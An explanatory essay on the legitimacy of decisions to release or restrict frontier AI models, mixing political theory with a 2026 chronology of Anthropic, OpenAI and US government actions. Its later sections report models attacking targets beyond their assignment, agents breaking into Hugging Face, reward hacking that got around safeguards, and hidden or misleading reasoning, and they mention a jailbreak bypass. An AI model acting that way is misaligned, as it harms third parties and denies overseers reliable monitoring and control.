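# Who may decide to release or restrict powerful AI: legitimacy, accountability and public acceptance

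## What makes a release decision legitimate

A release decision determines who may use an AI model, when, and on what terms. The companies that train the models, known as developers or labs, have mostly made these decisions themselves. The decisions matter most for frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time.

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model can break into widely used software. The software's maintainers could use the model to find and repair flaws, and criminals could use it to exploit them. The decision about who gets the model will help or harm the hospitals, banks and households that run the software, although most of them will never use the model and many are in other countries. Who may make that decision? Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced a question of this kind in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Some people think the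 developer may decide, others think a government should, and others think affected people must have a say. A fourth group asks what entitles anyone to keep the model from them.

### The choices, from closed to open

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that open and closed are not the only options for releasing a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reviewed five years of releases and arranged the options along a gradient of six levels. Four positions on that gradient matter most for the question of who decides.

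The most closed option is withholding, where the developer keeps a finished model for internal use only. Solaiman's examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. At the extreme, only a small group within the company knows that the model exists.

Under vetted access, only organisations or people that the developer or a government has approved may use the model. Vetting blocks many risky uses, but unapproved people can still get access. Solaiman points out that an approved user can share a password or a screen, which the developer cannot fully monitor. Vetting also leaves the developer or government with the power to choose who uses the model.

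Under general access, anyone who signs up can use the model. Users send requests to the developer's servers through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The model stays on those servers, so the developer can enforce rules of use, watch for misuse and cut users off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this kind of control "structured access".

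A developer releases a model with open weights by publishing its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may withhold the training code and data. Users who have the weights can weaken or remove the model's safety controls.

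Developers can also move along this range in steps. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between releases. In 2022 Stability AI began by offering access to its image generator Stable Diffusion through its servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A staged release therefore depends on the developer keeping the weights secure.

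A developer can recall a model, withdrawing it from customers who already use it. Recall works for vetted and general access, where the developer controls the servers, but it does not undo what users have already done. An intruder who learned of a flaw from the model still knows it. The developer can later restore a recalled model, though customers who built products on it will have had their service interrupted. A developer can also release a withheld model later, but a hospital that ran unrepaired software in the meantime will already have been exposed to attack. Open weights are the only form of release that cannot be recalled, because copies sit on machines the developer does not control. That is a good reason to demand more justification before publishing weights, but it does not show that waiting is harmless.

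This leaves open who should choose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that most release schemes consist of a developer's decisions about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead.

### Wise, rightful and accepted

Suppose the developer in the example gives its model only to a few dozen software maintainers. We can ask whether this prevented more harm than it caused, whether the developer had the right to decide for everyone affected, and whether those people accept the decision. These are separate questions, but people arguing about AI release often drift from one to another.

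*From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) uses two cases to distinguish making the right decision from having the right to make it. We may believe that a fair trial ended in a mistaken acquittal and still accept that the court was entitled to give it. An unelected dictator who sends food to famine victims does the correct thing but gains no right to rule by it. Similarly, a developer may keep a dangerous model away from criminals without having had the right to choose for everyone, and a legislature entitled to allow open access may choose badly. However, Nyrup adds that if a procedure regularly produces abhorrent results, we have reason to doubt its legitimacy.

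Normative legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, whether or not they believe the decider has that right. Acceptance is people's belief that a decider is entitled to decide, or their willingness to go along with the decision. Political scientists call acceptance "sociological legitimacy", and some writers shorten this to "legitimacy", which causes much confusion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), for example, uses the word for a belief held by the people subject to power.

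The right to decide and public acceptance can exist separately. A developer might tell the public that only its own staff can handle a model safely, hide test results that point the other way, and win wide approval for withholding the model. The developer then has acceptance, but approval won by deception doesn't give it the right to decide. An elected legislature might restrict the same model by a law passed within its powers and after open hearings, while most voters come to believe, falsely, that lobbyists wrote the law. The legislature still has the right to decide but lacks acceptance. The first kind of case is plausible. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, speculate that some officials convene citizens' assemblies (forums of randomly selected citizens) to make decisions look democratic, even at the expense of normative legitimacy.

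Public acceptance still matters in practice. Abiri's main example is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but their usefulness did not stop the public from questioning why a handful of firms should set the rules. The firms then risked losing users and facing tighter regulation.

Having a right to decide is also linked to people's ability to know about it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter but cannot prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority at all. On this view, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether a decider is entitled to decide, though people need not actually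 believe that it is. A developer that discloses neither its criteria nor its reasons would fail that test, however good its judgement.

Companies usually need no public mandate to decide what to sell, but Lazar's account of power gives a reason to hold some AI developers to a stricter standard. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. He argues that all such power needs justifying, but that the standards are permissive when little is at stake and strict when the stakes are high and someone uses the power to govern, that is, to set and enforce the norms by which an institution runs. His examples are systems such as credit scoring and social media feeds. The argument extends convincingly to the release of a model that can break into common software, because the developer's rule on access determines who can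 repair the flaws first, but much less so to the release of one that writes slightly better advertising copy.

Lazar separates what power is for, how the powerful use it and who has the right to use it. He uses "legitimacy" only for how power is used and calls the right to use it "proper authority", which comes closest to normative legitimacy as defined above. He rejects the view that using power wisely is enough to confer that right.

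### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists commonly identify three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput in a 2013 article on the European Union. According to Hutton Ferris and Kniess, input legitimacy comes from inclusive participation in a decision, throughput legitimacy from the qualities of the process, such as equal respect for those involved, and output legitimacy from the quality of the decision.

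In the example, input concerns whether the software maintainers, the hospitals and the wider public had a say before the developer decided. Throughput concerns whether the developer applied the same criteria to every applicant and gave each a fair hearing. Output concerns how many flaws the maintainers repaired and how many attacks followed.

A process can improve on one dimension of legitimacy without improving on the others. Hutton Ferris and Kniess find that a citizens' assembly may express respect for ordinary people, provided officials really listen, but adds little participation because only a few dozen or a few hundred people take part. Whether it leads to better decisions remains uncertain.

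Output fits awkwardly with the other two sources of legitimacy, because the famine case suggests that good results do not create a right to rule. A developer also needs the right to decide when it makes the decision, before the results are known. A long record of good results can strengthen a decider's claim, but it cannot be the whole basis for that claim when a model is unlike any before it.

### Four conditions from health care

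Health insurers have long had to make decisions that leave some people worse off for reasons those people may dispute. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for such decisions, called "accountability for reasonableness". They were thinking of private American health plans deciding which new treatments to cover.

The test is meant for disagreements about how much weight to give competing claims. Daniels, in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, notes that most people want to give the sickest patients some priority, but not without limit, and that they differ widely on how much. Formulas do not settle such disagreements. In 1990 a commission in Oregon ranked treatments by cost and benefit, and it placed tooth capping above appendectomy because one appendectomy cost about $4,000, many times the price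 of capping a tooth. Release decisions raise similar disputes. A developer with limited capacity might first serve the hospitals with the weakest defences, or the large software firms whose repairs would protect the most people.

Daniels argues that a vote alone is not enough to settle a moral question. Counting preferences is fair enough when a group can buy only one flavour of ice cream, but a moral conviction is more than a taste, and a majority can be wrong. The losing side has a better reason to comply if the winners relied on considerations that the losers also recognise as relevant. Daniels and Sabin therefore set conditions on the decision process, which the right-hand column adapts to AI.

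| Condition | What it requires of a health plan | Question for a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Make decisions and the reasons for them publicly accessible | Did the decider publish the decision and the reasons? |
| Relevant reasons | Rely on evidence, reasons and principles that managers, clinicians and patients can agree are relevant | Could those who lose by the decision accept the reasons as relevant, even if they would weigh them differently? |
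| Appeal and revision | Provide a way to challenge decisions and revise them in light of new evidence or arguments | Can people refused access, or exposed to harm, have the decision reconsidered? |
| Enforcement | Accept voluntary or public regulation that secures the other three | Who makes sure that the decider does all this? |

Published reasons build up a record, much like case law, that outsiders can use to check whether a decider treats similar cases alike. The relevance condition does not require agreement. A researcher whom the developer turns down may think it exaggerates the risk of misuse but still accept that misuse is a relevant consideration. A wish to hurt a competitor would not meet the condition. Appeal and revision provide contestability, which means that affected people can challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Together with enforcement, they bring a decider closer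 to accountability, a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The enforcement condition allows voluntary regulation, so a company could claim to meet it by supervising itself.

A decision can meet these conditions and still be unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* stresses that prior moral principles limit what a fair process may decide, so a body that discriminates by race or gender has not reached a fair result, whatever steps it followed.

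Critics say that the relevance condition is too vague to apply, and *The ethical canary* adds that people disagree about fair procedures just as they do about fair outcomes. Battisti and Mannelli (2025), in *Who decides who goes first?*, respond to the charge of vagueness that reasons must at least be impartial, coherent, explicit about their assumptions and consistent with the evidence. This minimum would exclude the worst justifications for a release decision, but not many of the contested ones. The condition is also harder to apply to AI than to health care. Daniels assumes that members of a health plan share a goal, since they joined a scheme to meet varied needs from limited funds. The affected publics of an AI model, meaning all groups whose interests a release or restriction changes, have not joined a common scheme, and a foreign bank and a domestic security agency may not even agree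 on what the decision is for.

### Who chose the decider

A developer could satisfy all four conditions even if nobody outside the company had chosen it to decide. Some writers therefore consider the conditions insufficient. Hutton Ferris and Kniess point out that public participation is not integral to the framework. Daniels values participation mainly because it reveals more reasons, and he doubts that lay participants can represent the public, since nobody elected them and nobody can remove them.

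Battisti and Mannelli, by contrast, argue that even in health care, a political representative advised by experts should set the criteria for rationing. They reject leaving the choice to the attending physician, a team of doctors or a team of experts. Reasonable people will continue to disagree about the criteria, they argue, and in a democracy that is a reason to give the choice to someone who answers to the public. Lazar likewise holds that the authority to govern comes from democratic authorisation. Abiri applies the point to companies, arguing that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, may improve how Meta uses its power but cannot justify Meta's having that power.

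In defence of Daniels and Sabin, a stricter test may be impossible to pass. *Legitimate allocation of public healthcare* (2009) explains that if legitimacy requires citizens' consent, and citizens agree on no single principle for setting priorities, legitimate rationing seems almost unattainable. Elections ease this difficulty because people can consent to who decides without agreeing on the decision. But elections authorise a government only on behalf of its own voters, and the software in the example runs everywhere. The principle that everyone affected should have a say would include people outside any existing electorate.

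## Who decided access to powerful models in 2026, and how

In 2026, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI and the US government decided who could use the most capable AI models. They made four such decisions between April and September. By November, employees of both companies were arguing about a fifth, whether some models should ever be made available outside the company.

### Claude Mythos Preview goes to chosen partners

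Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to a group of partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The stated aim was "to secure the world's most critical software" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). The partners could search for flaws in their own systems and repair them before attackers had a comparable tool.

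Anthropic chose the partners. By June they included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Pickaxe, a software vendor, put the total at roughly 150 organisations, mostly banks, software companies and health-care networks, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for an exact count.

Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

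Much of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model from answering when a user seems to be asking for help with an attack. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set Fable 5's to block many requests that were probably harmless, accepting that this would frustrate users. The company had withheld a whole model from the public in April, but in June it withheld mainly the hacking abilities.

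### Executive Order 14409

A week before that release, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, traces the order to the alarm over Mythos in April. The White House had nearly signed a very similar text in late May. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed that signing after it had already invited leading AI executives.

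According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the signed order lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before others get it. The May draft allowed up to 90, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The final text also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the framework's drafters must consult. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used separate powers to issue the directive against Anthropic's models.

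The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in two stages, the first of which determines which models it covers. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate", but the public sees neither the process nor the threshold. The process measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in some other way, for example in biology, would not qualify on that ground.

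For the second stage, the departments had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security rules, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. In the text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to these partners, so the public may wait longer, although news reports often describe the period as a wait before public release.

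Parts of the order aim to widen access. It directs officials to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

Under one clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, but this does not affect the government's other legal powers. Under another, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so it gives no right of appeal to a developer that disagrees with the NSA's designation or a hospital that officials leave off the list of trusted partners.

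### The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The directive barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether export control law fits the case.

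Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available. The company explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to identify their users.

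Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of why this happened. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed had led to the directive, and it judged the finding narrow and minor. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

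The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's guardrails that gave access to Mythos-level capabilities. Gold writes that the partner was Amazon, and Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had written the report on the bypass. Anthropic had not fixed the bypass when the directive arrived. Over the next two weeks, it trained a new classifier to block the technique.

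Both sides accepted that a bypass existed but disagreed about how much it unlocked. If the officials were right, any Fable 5 customer who learned the technique could have used abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. By Anthropic's account, the government had forced the recall of a popular product over abilities that competitors already sold.

Anthropic later published some evidence for its view. It said that many less capable models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of those flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing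 body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, but this account of its view comes from Anthropic. Gold describes the risks that the company and the government worked on together as "undisclosed".

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this directive did not follow such a process. It added that applying the directive's standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases of frontier models.

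The government ended the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations it had approved. Mythos 5 had the greater hacking abilities of the two models, but it came back first because a short list of known users was easier to clear than the general public. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from the next day. Access for the remaining Glasswing partners, some of them abroad, was still under discussion with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

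In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's own list is longer and includes earlier government access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

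The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. The first of these would have mattered most in the June dispute. Anthropic still offers the Fable line, including a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

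### GPT-5.6 starts with a government-approved list

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which was about to launch. On 25 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to reporters quoted by the blogger thezvi in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. The next day OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of partners. Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news".

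OpenAI's public announcement described a smaller government role than Altman's remarks to staff did. The announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, said that OpenAI had started small at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part, which is less than needing approval for each one. Gold describes the partners as government-approved, which fits Altman's account.

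An unnamed source gave the reason to the news site Axios, saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure models of that calibre had adequate safeguards. It was unclear what counted as Mythos-like. Thezvi, a critic of the arrangement, pointed out that a model may reproduce some of Mythos's individual findings without matching its overall ability. The same problem had come up with Fable 5 two weeks earlier.

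The Commerce Department had issued Anthropic a legal directive, whereas OpenAI complied with a request. Observers disagree about how free OpenAI was to refuse. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. It infers this from the order of events and cites no statement by OpenAI to support it. OpenAI did say that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

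On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That was within the 30 days in the executive order, although the framework meant to govern such reviews did not yet exist. Google did something similar with less publicity, saying on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

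Andrew Curran, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, predicted that such reviews would slow the release of models but not their development, so the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones the public can use would grow.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

The executive order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. On 3 August, an official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also declined to say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

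On 4 August officials presented the framework to companies in Washington. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller firms. Companies had earlier seen a draft and sent back changes. But at the presentation officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the text, so attendees have had to rely on memory.

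Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the presentation, gives the fullest account. The framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It states that nothing in it restricts open models after developers release them.

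During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model, requires storage in a high-security environment and calls for detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, because tests on an early version may not reflect the model customers will get. It is unclear from the sources who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could.

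A month later, on 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to start the process, who would review their models or exactly which models it covered. One source described the government's definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly when a model causes harm before its release. This gap mattered because in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

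The secrecy let companies that attended the briefing prepare for a review, while those not invited had to guess at the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to government records unless an exemption applies. On 2 September, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced the group's lawsuit to enforce that request. In a court filing on 15 September, the group narrowed its demands to four kinds of record, including the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for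 the scheme.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when the legal site Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, included among those questions which models the framework covers and who may see it. On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post that links to the official letter, reports that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and adds that it came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

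In its letter, the government justifies withholding the framework by citing exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents. A court could reject those grounds and order the government to release some or all of the text. For now, the public can read the executive order but not the rules that officials wrote to carry it out.

### OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra and shelves its successor

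OpenAI sorts its models by the harm they could do, and "Critical" is the highest level. On 1 September, the company said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level for cybersecurity. Axios reported the same day that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

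Two days later OpenAI began to release the rest of the model. According to the company's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI divided access much as Anthropic had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but put both levels under one model name. It plans to widen access and loosen some cyber safeguards over time through a programme called Daybreak.

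The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, using a version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. It published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reported that the model had carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

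OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised it to do.

This reason differs from the ones behind the earlier restrictions. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because criminals might misuse it, and choosing customers carefully can reduce that danger. A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous even with honest customers, so vetting them does little to help. It can also cause harm before the company releases it. According to *Scoop*, an Axios report of 24 November (Mills, 2026), unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face was therefore among the publics affected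 by these models before their release.

### Models that may stay inside the companies

Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The models had proved difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, but others doubted it and wanted the companies to stop training new models.

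The sources gave two main reasons. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around their safeguards. Second, researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

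One proposal is for companies to reserve future frontier models for internal use. They could still sell products built with the models, for example in science or mathematics. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Under this proposal, the public would get some of what the models produce, and the companies would decide which problems the models work on.

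Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and people who fear a technology may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills invented or misread the debate, but it does not show how many employees hold each view. The report describes a debate but no announced policy of permanently withholding models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

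Employees can argue for or against a release, but executives decide. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. People outside the companies know less than employees or executives do. That may change a little under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge. Its six signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

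### The decisions side by side

The table compares the decisions using the same questions. "Outside" means outside the body that decided, and "none known" doesn't rule out private arrangements. Astra's cyber features and GPT-6.1 Astra have separate rows because OpenAI restricted them for different reasons.

| Decision | Who decided? | What reason was public? | Who outside could check the evidence? | Who could appeal? | What ended the restriction, or would end it? |
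|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview for partners only (April) | Anthropic | The model could exploit software flaws, and defenders needed time to repair them | Partners with access to the model | None known | Anthropic released Fable 5, a guarded model of the same class, on 9 June; Mythos 5 stayed with approved users |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred to foreign nationals (12 June) | The Commerce Department; Anthropic then switched both off for everyone | A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards; Anthropic says the letter itself gave no specifics | Anthropic, and Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass | Anthropic negotiated with officials; no route known for users | The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after a new classifier and commitments from Anthropic |
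| GPT-5.6 in limited preview (26 June) | OpenAI, at the government's request; officials approved customers, according to Altman | OpenAI cited the request; an unnamed source cited "Mythos-like" capability | None known beyond OpenAI, the government and the preview partners | OpenAI negotiated with officials; no route known for customers | The government gave its go-ahead, and OpenAI released the model on 9 July |
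| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber features for testers only (September) | OpenAI | The model reached "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's own scale | The UK's AI Security Institute and approved testers | None known | OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (September) | OpenAI | Press reports said that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | None known | None known | OpenAI would have to judge the model safe enough to release |
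| Internal models that may never go on sale (reported 24 November) | Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, who have announced no final decision | Employees told Axios that the models were hard to control | None known | None known; employees can object internally | A reliable method of control, which some employees doubt is possible |

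## The case for letting developers decide

Companies made most of the access decisions of 2026, and some people think companies were the right ones to make them. Developers rarely argue for this directly. Their published policies mostly assume it and describe how the company will decide. Defenders can still offer four arguments: the company owns the model, knows it best, can act fastest and answers for the harm.

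### Owning the model

A developer that decides not to sell a finished model has taken nothing from anyone, just as a carmaker that scraps a prototype owes drivers nothing. If the company may keep the model from everybody, it seems free to share it with a few. OpenAI took this position in April 2026 over GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that it offered only to approved organisations. According to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, a spokesperson told TIME magazine that limiting access let the company give vetted users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk.

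Even people without access to a restricted model may benefit from it. Only a small group of vetted customers can use GPT-6 Cyber. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun releasing fixes, which go to everyone who uses the browser.

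American law left developers largely free to decide whether to release their models. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an article in favour of regulation, says that when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, no regulator could have demanded the model and no government could have stopped a general release. The claim about stopping a release looked weaker two months later, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5.

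Ownership is a much better argument for withholding a model than for releasing one. Owning something does not normally give anyone the right to endanger others with it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told TIME that nobody lets companies decide how much toxic waste to put in his child's drinking water. Giving only some organisations access to a model can also leave the others worse off. TIME cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models have trailed closed ones by three to seven months. A hospital that was denied access could therefore face attackers with a comparable model within the year, without having had the chance to use one to fix its own security flaws.

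### Knowledge and speed

A developer can test versions of a model that outsiders never see. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, staff test a version that almost never refuses requests, with the best tools available, to help estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The developer also knows how it trained the model and can repeat the tests as the model changes.

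But even a developer that knows more about its model than anyone else can know too little to judge the risk. Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but the results do not show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. A developer also knows little about the places where its model will do harm. A hospital, for example, knows better than OpenAI how old its own software is. Even complete knowledge would not settle whether expertise gives anyone authority over other people.

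The argument from speed is that an outside regulator could hardly act as quickly as a developer, and GPT-6 Astra is a good example. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes tests from "the past few days" and a conclusion the company had reached the night before. OpenAI published the finding and paused some internal work on the model within a day. It has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety statement of 18 November.

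Governments can also move quickly, though. The directive against Fable 5 arrived three days after the model went on sale. Speed also matters mostly for stopping a model. A mistaken pause means a delay of days or weeks, and the company can lift it. Releases are rarely so urgent, so a developer could keep the power to stop a model at once but need someone else's agreement before putting it on sale.

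### Answering for the harm

One argument for letting developers decide is that the decision should belong to whoever bears its consequences. A developer that releases a dangerous model risks lawsuits, lost customers and the departure of its staff. Officials who wrongly block a useful model, or approve a dangerous one, rarely face personal consequences.

Developers face legal consequences too weak to support this argument. As Just Security explains, the laws in California and New York make developers disclose what their frontier models can do, but do not let regulators halt a release or demand particular safeguards. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let the state's attorney general sue for damages when a model caused or materially enabled a catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks, without specifying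 by how much. Victims may still bring ordinary lawsuits, but if a criminal misused the model, they would have to persuade a court that the developer should be held liable.

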